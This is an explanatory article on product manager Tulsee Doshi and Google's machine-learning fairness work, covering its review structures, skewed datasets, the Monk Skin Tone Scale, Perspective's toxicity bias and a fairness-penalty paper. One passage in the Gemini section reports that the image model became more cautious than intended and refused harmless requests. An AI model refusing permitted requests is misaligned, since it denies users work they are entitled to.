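# Tulsee Doshi on building fairness and responsibility into Google's AI products

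## Who is Tulsee Doshi, and how did Google organise its fairness work?

Tulsee Doshi is a product manager at Google who leads product work on Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other services. A product manager decides what a product should do and what to build first, and gets engineers, researchers and designers to work toward those goals. Before Gemini, Doshi spent five years doing this job for Responsible AI, the central Google group that gave product teams research, tools and advice on fairness and safety. In interviews from those years, she explained how a large company might make AI products that work for all of their users.

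Most software follows rules written by a programmer, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, called training data. A training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those examples. In an evaluation, developers run the model on fresh examples and count its mistakes. Timnit Gebru, then a Google researcher, warned that if the training data carry society's biases, the model's results may carry them too. She said this in *Meet the Googlers working to ensure tech is for everyone*, a joint interview that Google published with her, Doshi and their colleague Tiffany Deng.

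An evaluation can miss this. Suppose a speech-to-text model gets 950 of 1,000 test recordings right, for an overall score of 95%. If 900 of the speakers have an accent that is common in the training data, and the model gets 873 of their recordings right, it gets only 77 of the other 100 right. The product then fails almost a quarter of the time for users with less common accents.

### What Doshi means by fairness

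Analytics India Magazine's *Interview with Tulsee Doshi, Google Head of Product* defines machine-learning fairness as the practice of ensuring that products built on machine learning work well for every user and do not exclude, stereotype, offend or harm people. The wording is the magazine's, but Doshi spoke similarly when Google asked her to explain her job to someone outside the industry. She described it as "making sure everyone has positive experiences with our products", without anyone feeling excluded or stereotyped, especially because of their identity.

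That broad definition covers two kinds of failure. The speech model above works less well for some people than for others, and a developer can measure that difference. A photo app might make equally few errors for everyone but still attach an insulting label to one person's picture, and an average error rate wouldn't show how bad that is. Doshi told Analytics India Magazine that a team can settle on consistent metrics for certain uses, but that it should also do user research and testing. What counts as fair depends on the product and where people use it.

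On a family visit, Doshi and her mother found that Doshi's face unlocked her mother's iPhone. Doshi called this a security risk but "not a proven case of bias", because she and her mother look alike and showing unfairness would require checking whether such failures mostly affect particular groups. Her worst-case example was American courts that use machine-learning models to help decide on bail or early release, where a biased model can keep people in jail.

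### From YouTube to Gemini

Doshi took a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems (a mix of computing, philosophy, psychology and linguistics) and a master's in computer science at Stanford, according to Google's profile of her, *Tulsee Doshi*. She told Google's interviewer that she arrived at university interested in mathematics and kept noticing a gap between what she was studying and the people it might help. Classes in child psychology and the philosophy of AI led her towards a job that combined the two. She joined Google as an intern and then went through its training scheme for associate product managers, according to the company's podcast People of AI (2023). She worked on YouTube's video recommendations before moving to fairness.

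The dates of Doshi's fairness work have to be inferred. Her joint interview with Gebru is undated but must come from before December 2020, when Gebru left. The Analytics India Magazine interview is also undated, but in it Doshi mentions the "latest Pixel camera" and its Real Tone feature, which Google launched in 2021, and a research centre founded "this past year", which must be the one Google announced in February 2021. That puts the interview in late 2021 or early 2022. On 4 December 2023 People of AI still introduced her as head of product for Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology. Google's *Listen to a deep dive conversation about Gemini 2.0* (2024), posted on 11 December, identifies her as head of product for Gemini models. Counting back five years from a move between those two dates gives a start around 2018 or 2019.

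Her present rank is slightly unclear. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026) called her a product vice president in May 2026. Google's profile page calls her Senior Director and Head of Product for the Gemini Model. That page links to the launch of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later model than the Gemini 3.5 that Fast Company asked about. Google's title is therefore safer to use, though the page's links could have been updated without its biography.

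### Two teams with similar names

While Doshi worked on fairness at Google, two groups did most of the central work. Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team handled policy and governance. Google founded the team in 2018, when it published its AI Principles, with about half a dozen full-time staff. Marian Croak's Center for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, where Doshi worked, did technical research and built tools. Croak, a vice president of engineering with over 200 patents, founded the center within Google Research in February 2021.

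Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*, interviewed both leaders and gave an example of how the teams worked together. Researchers at Google Translate had made a dataset for studying gender bias. Gennai's staff reviewed it against the AI Principles and recommended publishing a data card, a short public document describing a dataset's origin, contents and purpose. Croak's team had designed the data card format, and one of its designers helped the Translate team make one.

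Doshi says, as relayed by Analytics India Magazine, that she and Croak drove the strategy for the new centre and brought over 100 researchers and engineers into one organisation, and that she set its priorities and saw its work through into products. The magazine also credits her with leading over 30 launches that made Google products more inclusive. Both figures come from Doshi. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) also describes the consolidation, with dozens of teams merging into a group that was "growing to 200 experts", and Bloomberg reported the merger at the time. The launches are harder to assess, because their number doesn't measure how much any product improved.

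### How help reached a product team

In the same interview, Doshi said the central organisation reached product teams through company-wide goals, tools and case studies, hands-on support, review forums, and channels for bringing in other perspectives. The following example, which uses an invented app but bodies and tools that existed in 2021, shows how these were supposed to work. A Google team wants its messaging app to turn spoken notes into text.

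The team would start from the AI Principles. The original version set seven objectives: AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that fit the other objectives. It also listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The commitment on unfair bias is the most relevant to the speech team. It makes them answerable for a performance gap between accents, but doesn't specify how large a gap is too large.

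The team could then use the Responsible AI Toolkit, which includes Fairness Indicators, software that breaks a model's test results down by group. It could also read a case study by colleagues who had already faced the problem. Doshi told Analytics India Magazine that lowering the barrier for developers was critical, and that the toolkit was in use in "hundreds of pipelines internally and externally" (a pipeline is the chain of steps that produces a model). She said that teams differ in experience and work under different pressures, and that the central group had to adapt to each team's situation.

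If the tools show the gap and more recordings do not close it, the team brings the problem to office hours. If nobody there has an answer, researchers from the central group join the project. Many of the 30-odd launches needed new methods, which Google then published as papers.

Meanwhile, other people test the feature. Google had a Product Inclusion team that could recruit testers from its Employee Resource Groups, staff associations for people who share a background. Gennai's group ran tests called ProFair, short for product fairness. In *Meet 3 women who test Google products for fairness*, a ProFair analyst told Google's interviewer that she looked for problems "far ahead of launch time", while the product team could still fix them. By late 2021 the programme had more than 70 trained advisers in 40 offices.

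The last step was a review, which Google's 2021 update described as having three levels. Privacy, user-experience and safety specialists inside the product team handled the first. The second consisted of Gennai's central review committee and separate committees for areas such as Cloud and health. The third was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives that took the hardest cases and those likely to set a precedent, so an ordinary transcription feature would probably never reach it.

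Most of this is advice, and a team that is behind schedule can skip office hours and leave the case studies unread. Reviewers, however, can say no, and there is decent evidence that they sometimes did. In 2019 a Google Cloud committee looked at products for judging creditworthiness and decided that, with the technology and data of the day, they could disadvantage people by gender or race. It confirmed the decision in 2020. Another Cloud committee, made up of four senior executives who had to agree unanimously, turned down many custom projects of the same type, and Cloud then paused such work. The executive council also backed a decision in 2018 not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. These cases come from Google's own report, and in them the company gave up business it might have won. Doshi gave the magazine no example of a launch that a review had stopped.

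Doshi saw that structure alone would not be enough. In the joint interview with Google, she named company culture as one of the main difficulties and said that much depends on whether organisations and product creators "get rewarded for thinking about a broader set of people". Rewards of that kind are for management to decide.

### Gebru, Mitchell and the new centre

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. In early December 2020 Gebru left after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models, a category that later included Gemini. Executives had demanded that she retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru said Google fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Grant and Bass (2021) reported both versions in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, and Fortune (2021) added that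 Gebru had also raised questions about the company's treatment of Black employees. Two weeks after she left, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands for new policies and new leadership.

Croak's centre was partly an answer to this. Grant and Bass called the reorganisation a move to stabilise the ethics teams "after months of chaos". It moved the Ethical AI team and several other fairness groups to Croak from Megan Kacholia, the manager whom employees had criticised over Gebru's dismissal. In the official announcement, *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google*, Hejazi Moghadam (2021) quoted Croak asking "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" and hoping for a more diplomatic conversation in a field full of conflict. One team member complained of being among "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon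 Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*.

The next day, 19 February 2021, Google fired Mitchell. She had been locked out of her work account since January, after searching company email for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination, a source told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Google told Axios that a review had confirmed multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. That day it also told staff that it had finished investigating Gebru's exit. It did not release the findings, but it tied executives' pay to diversity efforts. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the Ethical AI team regarded as a key ally, resigned in April, BloombergQuint reported in *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

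By the end of the year, Google was presenting the episode as a lesson learned. It wrote in its progress update that "after a prominent researcher left", it made its research review more consistent and transparent, assigned human-resources specialists to sensitive departures and more than doubled its staff-retention team. Its executive council also considered large language models that year. The council let research continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under the AI Principles.

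Doshi mentioned neither departure in her conversation with Analytics India Magazine, and it would be wrong to assign her a view. But the dispute is relevant to the system she described, because each of her channels helps a product team that wants to do better, and none settles what happens when a Google researcher concludes that a whole line of products is a mistake and wants to publish the reasons. The 2021 changes to research review addressed that problem directly and left the decision with Google.

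### The teams move, and the Principles change

Early in 2024 Gennai, the founder of Responsible Innovation, left the team, and Google transferred 90% of its staff to Trust and Safety, a group within the company's global affairs division. Employees wondered whether Google could still keep its promise of responsible development, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. That April Google also broke up Croak's side of the arrangement, moving the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in *Building for our AI future*, a memo to all staff, that the teams were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He argued that the changes would make responsibility clearer at each stage, and he promised more testing and standard launch requirements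 for AI features. Doshi moved to Gemini at some point in the same twelve months.

The memo's reasoning is good and fits Doshi's belief that fairness belongs in every stage of development, but it makes the next move harder to explain. In late August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, reports that some members feared for their independence and their access to Gemini's developers. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.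 The company replied that many teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". These 90 people may not be the ones who moved in 2024. Even so, Google justified the 2024 move by closeness to the models and the 2026 move by closeness to other responsibility staff, and it cannot have given the two arguments the same weight both times.

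Google also revised its AI Principles. In February 2025 it replaced the 2018 text with a shorter one and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the revision, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The new text still includes avoiding unfair bias, but as part of a sentence about design and testing rather than as a separate principle.

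Little changes on paper for a team like the one with the speech feature. The revised text still treats unfair bias as something to avoid, and Google's latest responsibility update (Google, 2026) still describes expert review before launches. The dropped list mattered more to other employees. Several said publicly that they had resigned over an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The 2018 text excluded weapons but not military customers, so whether the deal would have broken the old rules depends on what the military does with the technology. The revision shows how much of the system Doshi described rested on a document that Google's leadership could rewrite.

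## How should a team collect data so that a product works for everyone?

Doshi answered this question in May 2019 in a talk she gave with her colleague Jacqueline Pan at Google I/O, the company's developer conference. The talk also covered measuring errors and designing around them, but Doshi began with data, which she introduced with a drawing game.

In Quick, Draw!, a player draws a familiar object, such as a shoe, and a model guesses what it is. Google trained the model on the players' own drawings. The team expected varied data because anyone in the world could play, but most people drew much the same shoe. As those drawings accumulated, the model failed to recognise other kinds of shoe.

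Doshi gave two possible reasons for the skew. People everywhere may have picked the same shoe to draw, or the people who chose to play may have been unusual. A team would need to know which, because recruiting new players fixes only the second problem. If everyone draws the same shoe, the team has to ask for boots and sandals by name. Doshi called the skew "a social issue first", which the technology then made worse.

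Her next example was Google Clips, a camera that automatically filmed memorable moments with friends, family and pets. The team realised that if its training pictures showed only certain types of families, the camera would recognise only those. So the team collected pictures around the world, of different families in different surroundings and lighting, and used them to train the model and to test it under each condition. The Clips team chose in advance what had to vary, whereas Quick, Draw! used whatever players sent. Choosing in advance seems the better method, but Doshi gave no error rates for Clips, so it's hard to say how much the extra pictures helped.

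She also told developers to ask who can't get the product, since those people never show up in its data. She warned that the data a team needs will change, because people rarely use a product the way its makers expected.

### The Inclusive Images Competition

A team often has to use a dataset that someone else collected. In *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition*, Doshi (2018) announced a contest to test whether better training methods could make up for a skewed set of images. Google ran it on Kaggle, its site for data-science contests, with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

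The skewed dataset was Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million labelled photographs, mostly from North America and Western Europe. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) traced the country of origin of roughly 2 million of them and found that 1% came from China and 2% from India. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Inclusive Images Competition spurs development of less biased image classification AI* (2018), a model trained on the collection labelled a white bride in a Western dress "wedding" and "bride". It labelled a bride of Asian descent in traditional dress "clothing", "event" and "performance art", and did not recognise that the picture contained a person.

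Entrants trained their models on 1.7 million pictures from Open Images, with 7,178 possible labels. They could not use other datasets, models that somebody had already trained, or information about where a photo was taken. Google tested the models on photographs that volunteers around the world contributed through its Crowdsource app. In the first stage, entrants could check their scores on about 33,000 pictures and see the correct labels for 1,000 of them. They then submitted a final model, which Google tested on 100,000 new pictures from a different mix of places.

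The score, called F2, combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that the model finds):

F2 = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

Omitting a correct label lowers a model's score more than adding a wrong one. A model with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.71, while one with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.54.

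Ostyakov and Nikolenko (2019), in *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift*, described their winning entry. They trained several image-recognition networks in the ordinary way. Then they retrained only the last layer of each network, the part that converts detected features into labels, using the 1,000 labelled pictures from the first stage. Finally they averaged the outputs of many such networks, some with more of this retraining than others. These are the F2 scores:

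| Version | Pictures like the training data | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Last layer retrained on the 1,000 pictures | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Final mixture | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Retraining with a thousand pictures raised the model's score on the second test by about half but halved its score on familiar pictures. The model had mostly gained accuracy on one set of places by losing it on another. The final mixture recovered much of that loss, but the model still did far worse on the second test than on familiar pictures. Geography doesn't explain the whole gap, because some of the test labels were inconsistent or far too specific, such as "Boeing 737 next generation".

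So little data helped so much partly because, as Ostyakov and Nikolenko found, most objects looked fairly similar from place to place. How often each label applied did change, and retraining the last layer corrected for that. They had also noticed, from maps that Google published with the contest, that the two test sets came from similar places. They attributed most of their success to this similarity, which they thought was "probably unintentional".

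The organisers wanted models that could cope with places "unseen or poorly represented at the time of training" (Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues, *The Inclusive Images Competition*, 2019), but the winners had a small sample from nearly the same places they were tested on. Their result is good evidence for Doshi's advice to collect data from the people a product is for, and rather weak evidence that clever training can replace that data.

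In its report from the conference, VentureBeat wrote that the top three systems kept relatively high accuracy in both stages, although the winner's score fell from 0.58 to 0.39. Four of the top five models now recognised a person in the two photographs Google had used to show the problem, but still didn't produce the label "bride". Ostyakov told Creighton (2018), in *Highlights From NeurIPS 2018*, that the problem "was not solved yet" and doubted that neural networks could ever make unbiased predictions.

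### Open Images Extended

After the contest, Google released over 478,000 more of the volunteers' photographs. Batra and Barnes (2018) announced the release in *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended* and thanked Doshi, among others, for her work on it. In *Crowdsource by Google*, Sarin, Pipatsrisawat and colleagues (2019) estimated that the addition increased the Indian subcontinent's representation in Open Images by 250%.

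That is a real improvement on 2%. The pictures came from more than 70 countries, but a large majority were from India, with some from the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. A developer who trained only on the new set would replace a Western skew with an Indian one, and a team building a product for Nigeria or Indonesia would find little useful data in either set.

Crowdsource users chose what to photograph, and the app gave them levels and badges partly for how much they contributed, so the trouble with the shoes could easily come back. According to Google's *Open Images Extended* page, the pictures are on average simpler than the originals and often show a single object in the centre. A model that learns to find a cooking pot in them may still miss one on a crowded shelf. Google also blurred all the faces to protect people's privacy, so the set can't be used to check whether a camera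 detects everyone's faces equally well.

Croak's team designed data cards, which are short descriptions of datasets, to warn developers about such things. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) laid out the card so that a reader can start with a summary and move on to the details. A developer who reads that most of the pictures come from India, with blurred faces, knows before training what else to collect. Developers still have to read the card and collect the missing data themselves.

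### The Monk Skin Tone Scale

To check a face detector for bias, a team needs pictures of faces and a way to sort them by skin tone. Most of the technology industry used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dates from 1975 and has six types. Dermatologists use it to estimate how skin will react to ultraviolet light, and they assign a type partly by asking how easily a person burns. According to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), the scale began with four types, and its author added the two darkest later.

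Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects people's lives, designed a ten-shade scale that describes how skin looks. Google released it in May 2022 for anyone to use. "It's much more representative," Doshi said in Axios' *Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model*. Gebru tweeted the same day that she had introduced Google to Monk's work. Doshi also told Axios that Google was trying to improve the team's culture, partly by making it easier for members to criticise the company.

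To test a face detector with the scale, people label each face with a shade, and developers run the detector and compare the share of faces it misses at each shade. Extra shades can expose a failure that broad categories would hide. Suppose a detector misses 2% of faces at each of two neighbouring shades and 14% at a third. If a coarser scale combines these three equal-sized groups, the team sees only a 6% miss rate and can't tell that the detector misses far more faces in one group.

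Google said that it used the scale in this way to evaluate and improve its face detection. It also used the scale to check new Real Tone photo filters. Real Tone had started as a Pixel 6 camera feature for capturing darker skin better. In image search, people looking for "bridal makeup looks" could narrow the results by skin tone, and broader searches for people began to show a greater range of tones. Doshi acknowledged that reordering results has limits when she told Axios that the web has long been biased in whose pictures people take and publish.

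### Feeling represented and being measured accurately

*Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (Monk and Eyee, 2024) reports a survey of 2,214 people in the United States about three skin tone scales: Fitzpatrick's, Monk's, and that of the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents, especially women, people of colour and people with darker skin, found Fitzpatrick's the least inclusive. The survey found no statistically meaningful difference between Monk's ten shades and Fenty's 40 in how well people felt represented.

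This was convenient for Google, whose *A closer look at the research* calls reliably labelling photographs with 40 shades "an almost impossible task". But Monk was testing his own scale with a Google product manager, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two scales are equal. More importantly, the survey measured whether people could see themselves in the shades. Monk said that the scale was not just about a "precise numeric value", which is fine for a makeup search. A developer comparing error rates also needs different people to give the same face the same shade, and that shade to match the skin.

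Schumann and colleagues, a Google team that included Monk, tested whether people agree on which shade to assign. They thanked Doshi for her contribution. The team took 1,515 images of 19 people, covering all ten shades, in good and bad lighting. Five photographers in India and five in the United States labelled a selection. Trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled the whole set, giving each image five labels from each country, or 25 in total. The researchers then compared the median label with Monk's own.

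Annotators within each country agreed closely. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.90 to 0.96 on the well-lit portraits and 0.82 to 0.95 on the difficult ones. Their combined median was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. The photographers did slightly worse, with 89% within one shade in India and 83% in the United States.

Agreement between countries was weaker. For one person, the photographers in India mostly chose shades 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. The larger group of annotators also differed by region. Their labels for 86,809 faces from Open Images again showed regional differences, as well as the dataset's strong skew towards lighter skin. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten annotators for a difficult image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

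The standard of success is generous. Allowing one shade either way covers three of the ten shades, which gives up some of the detail that the extra shades were supposed to add. Because the reference was Monk's judgement, the study shows that trained people can learn to use the scale as he does, but not whether he judged anyone's skin correctly.

Independent researchers have since found less agreement. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) had three annotators rate the foreheads and cheeks of 90 hospital patients in San Francisco. Each annotator was consistent over repeated ratings, but they often disagreed with one another. Agreement on the Monk scale was 0.64, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.85, and agreement was similar on the Fitzpatrick scale, at 0.66. The annotators also rated both light- and dark-skinned patients closer to the middle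 of the scale than the patients rated themselves.

These results don't flatly contradict Google's. Agreement statistics are higher when the people in the sample differ a lot in skin tone, and Google chose its 19 models to span the scale, while the patients' own ratings were most often a 4. The patients also rated themselves without a mirror. But a hospital ward is closer to the conditions in which most developers find their pictures, and many of them use three annotators.

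Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, compared the scales with instrument readings, which the earlier studies had not done. They examined 1,329 patches of skin on 64 patients at a cancer centre and measured many of them with a colorimeter, a device that reads skin colour directly. Two people using the Monk scale in the clinic agreed well (0.75, where 1 is perfect). Monk shades also matched the measured colours better than Fitzpatrick types did, though on one of the two measures the groups overlapped heavily for every scale. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the Fitzpatrick scale, because a doctor gave each patient a single type from a questionnaire while the Monk raters looked at each patch.

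Raters did worse with photographs, choosing shades about 0.7 of a step lighter from pictures taken in white light than in person. Weir and colleagues also complain that nobody has published how the Monk scale's shades were chosen or spaced, and that its reported validation is based on whether people feel included.

Still, their study contains the best argument for using the Monk scale. They ran a melanoma-detection model on harmless skin lesions and compared its risk scores across groups. The scores differed more when lesions were sorted by Monk shade than by Fitzpatrick type, and they were higher at shades 8 and 9. An imprecise scale can reveal an unfair error of that size, but a team needs a more precise one to claim that no such error exists, because noisy labels mix the groups together and make a model look fairer than it is.

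Software may eventually do the labelling. *Beyond Fitzpatrick* (2025) reports that an automatic method classified dermatology images with 89% to 92% accuracy on the Monk scale, compared with at most 20% on the Fitzpatrick scale. Everyday photographs are harder to classify. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) provides 42,313 such photographs of 3,564 people, labelled on the Monk scale, but still describes the task as an unsolved challenge. One difficulty is that the Monk scale's reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting, according to *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026).

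### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, people who asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or of America's founding fathers got images of people of various races, and Google stopped the product from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president then in charge of Google Search, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. A request for a person walking a dog leaves the person's appearance open, unlike a request for the founding fathers. Raghavan added that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. It is unclear whether Doshi had moved to Gemini by then. Google's image generators can also show too little variety. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities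 in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared several companies' models and found that Google's Imagen-4 Fast produced the least varied skin tones.

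## How can a team find and reduce unfair errors?

In her 2019 talk with Pan, Doshi warned that even perfectly balanced training data don't guarantee a fair model. A team also has to run the model and count its mistakes for each group. Her main example was Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores online comments from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to find them toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The New York Times and other publishers built Perspective into their comment systems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

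A user noticed that Perspective gave "I am straight" a score of 0.04 and "I am gay" a score of 0.86. Both statements are harmless, but Perspective classed the second as likely to seem toxic.

### Two kinds of harm

Doshi used these scores to distinguish two problems. Representational harm occurs when a product repeats a stereotype or a demeaning association, such as a link between the word "gay" and abuse, and a single instance can hurt someone. Unequal error rates occur when a product makes mistakes more often for some groups than for others. A team could correct the score for "I am gay" by hand, and the product could still wrongly flag thousands of other comments that mention gay people.

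The team looked for representational harm by replacing the identity in a sentence such as "I am Muslim" with "Jewish" or "Christian" and comparing the model's scores. Only one word changes, so any difference in score must come from that word. The test is easy to run, but it would miss a model that gave all three sentences the same wrong score, such as 0.86. Doshi also recommended having people deliberately try to make the product fail.

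Measuring error rates requires many comments that people have already labelled as toxic or harmless. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw did it. For one measure, Jigsaw paired random harmless comments that mentioned a certain group with random toxic comments that didn't, and calculated how often the model gave the toxic comment the higher score. A perfect model would have a result of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

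The first version of Perspective scored 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual" on 77,000 short sentences that Jigsaw generated from templates. The 0.43 means that the model usually rated a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it.

### Hiding identity words and adding data

Perspective was trained on online comments, where people often mention gay people to attack them. In a later collection of 1.8 million real comments, Borkan and colleagues found that 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A model trained on such comments can lower its overall error by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

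Doshi compared several remedies. The simplest is to hide identity words from the model, so that "Some people are Indian" becomes "Some people are [identity]". The model can't treat one identity differently from another, so it passes the swap test automatically. But hiding these words also removes information the model sometimes needs, such as the word "gay" when someone uses it as an insult.

A team can instead add examples in which people use identity words in ordinary or positive ways. Google's Project Respect collected such statements around the world, including one from a Lithuanian at a pride parade who praised their gay friends. Developers can also generate short sentences from templates, or have the training program pick more examples of the kind the model classifies with the least confidence. The last method seems a poor fit for the original problem, because a score of 0.86 for "I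 am gay" is wrong but not especially uncertain.

The remaining option is to change the training objective, the quantity that training is designed to minimise, so that it penalises unequal treatment. Doshi's 2019 paper, discussed below, used this approach. For Perspective, however, she credited the improvement mainly to adding synthetic examples and other data.

By version 6, the scores on the template sentences had risen from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". Doshi told her audience that the improvement she showed came from short synthetic sentences, and that bias in real comments was more complex. Borkan and colleagues had already tested both versions on real comments. Version 6 did better for most groups on comments shorter than 100 characters, but the two versions differed much less on all comments together. This was partly because the first version had been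 less biased on longer comments, and because Jigsaw had added most of its new data to the short ones. The scores for comments mentioning Black or Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups, so the new data seems to have helped mainly with the groups and comment lengths it covered.

Perspective's later record is worse than the 2019 slides suggested. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, and they cite findings that it flagged African-American English and LGBTQ content too often while missing hate aimed at marginalised groups. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Some language model developers, including Google, used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data, which would also have removed harmless writing by and about these groups. Hartmann and colleagues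 acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. Jigsaw will shut the service down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Wrongly flagged items in a Google product

Doshi's most detailed public work on unfair errors is *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen et al., 2019), a paper she wrote with eight Google colleagues. The paper examines a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) in an unnamed product. The classifier predicts whether an item breaks the product's policy, and the product penalises any item whose score passes a threshold. Each item belongs to a user, so a mistaken penalty harms that user.

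People could not check every item at Google, so several human raters scored each item in a sample from 0 to 1, and the team treated the average as the truth. An item counts as harmless if its average is below the threshold. A small number of users had volunteered their demographic details, so the team could compare groups.

The comparison used the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the model wrongly flags. Equality of opportunity requires this rate to be the same for every group:

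P(flagged | harmless, in the group) = P(flagged | harmless, not in the group)

The product was far from meeting it. The model wrongly flagged harmless items from one group 5.3 times as often as harmless items from everyone else, and for another group the ratio was 2.18. The paper calls them only Group 1 and Group 2. The team also found, from less data, that the model generally missed fewer rule-breaking items from these groups. Both results mean that the groups faced stricter enforcement.

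### Comparing items of similar difficulty

Beutel and colleagues found that for one demographic group, more of the harmless items had ratings close to the threshold, where human raters were unsure. They considered a model's mistakes on such items understandable, so they proposed conditional equality, which compares false positive rates only among items that are alike in some stated respect. They matched items by average human rating, which they used as a measure of difficulty.

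To get a single number, they calculate the difference at each level of difficulty and take a weighted sum:

Gap = sum over levels of [weight × (group's false positive rate − other users' false positive rate)]

The weights add up to 1. A team can weight every level equally or give more weight to the levels most common among the group's own items, which better reflects what the group's members experience.

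This can change the result a lot. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of easy harmless items and 20% of borderline ones, whichever group they come from.

| | Easy items | Borderline items | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% |
| Group B | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6% |

The model wrongly flags harmless items from group B about three times as often as those from group A, which violates equality of opportunity. But at each level of difficulty, the two groups have the same rate of wrongly flagged harmless items, so the conditional gap is zero however the levels are weighted.

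If group B's items really are harder to judge, this is useful to know, because the team should work on borderline cases in general. But if the raters misread group B's slang as hostile, they would give ordinary posts higher scores. Those posts would then count as borderline, and a model trained on the scores would learn to flag them. The conditional gap would still be zero, and the team would conclude that group B posts difficult material when in fact the raters had scored it wrongly.

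Ordinary equality of opportunity doesn't solve this either. If raters score a harmless post above the threshold, it counts as harmful, so neither metric records the penalty as a mistake.

Beutel and colleagues state that they assume unbiased raters, and they ask for more research on detecting rater bias. The assumption is weak, since studies cited by Hartmann and colleagues show that raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they label toxic in edge cases, which are the cases that conditional equality sets apart.

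A team that uses the metric should therefore report the overall rates next to it, as Beutel and colleagues did with their 5.3 and 2.18.

The choice of what to hold constant also affects which unfair errors a team finds. A team that compared items only within the same use case would accept a model that performs badly on one use case, as long as it did so for everyone. If one group prefers that use case, its members would bear most of the errors.

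### Adding a penalty to training

Most users had not shared their demographic details, and the product could not identify which group an item came from. The team therefore could not give each group its own threshold and needed a method that used group membership only during training.

Its solution was to add a penalty to the training objective:

Total loss = prediction error + λ × |correlation between prediction and group membership|

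The program calculates the correlation among harmless items only, because equality of opportunity concerns those items. If the model tends to score one group's harmless items higher, the correlation moves away from zero and the penalty grows. The absolute value makes the penalty the same whichever group gets the higher scores. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. At zero, training proceeds as usual, and at higher values it gives up more accuracy to weaken the correlation.

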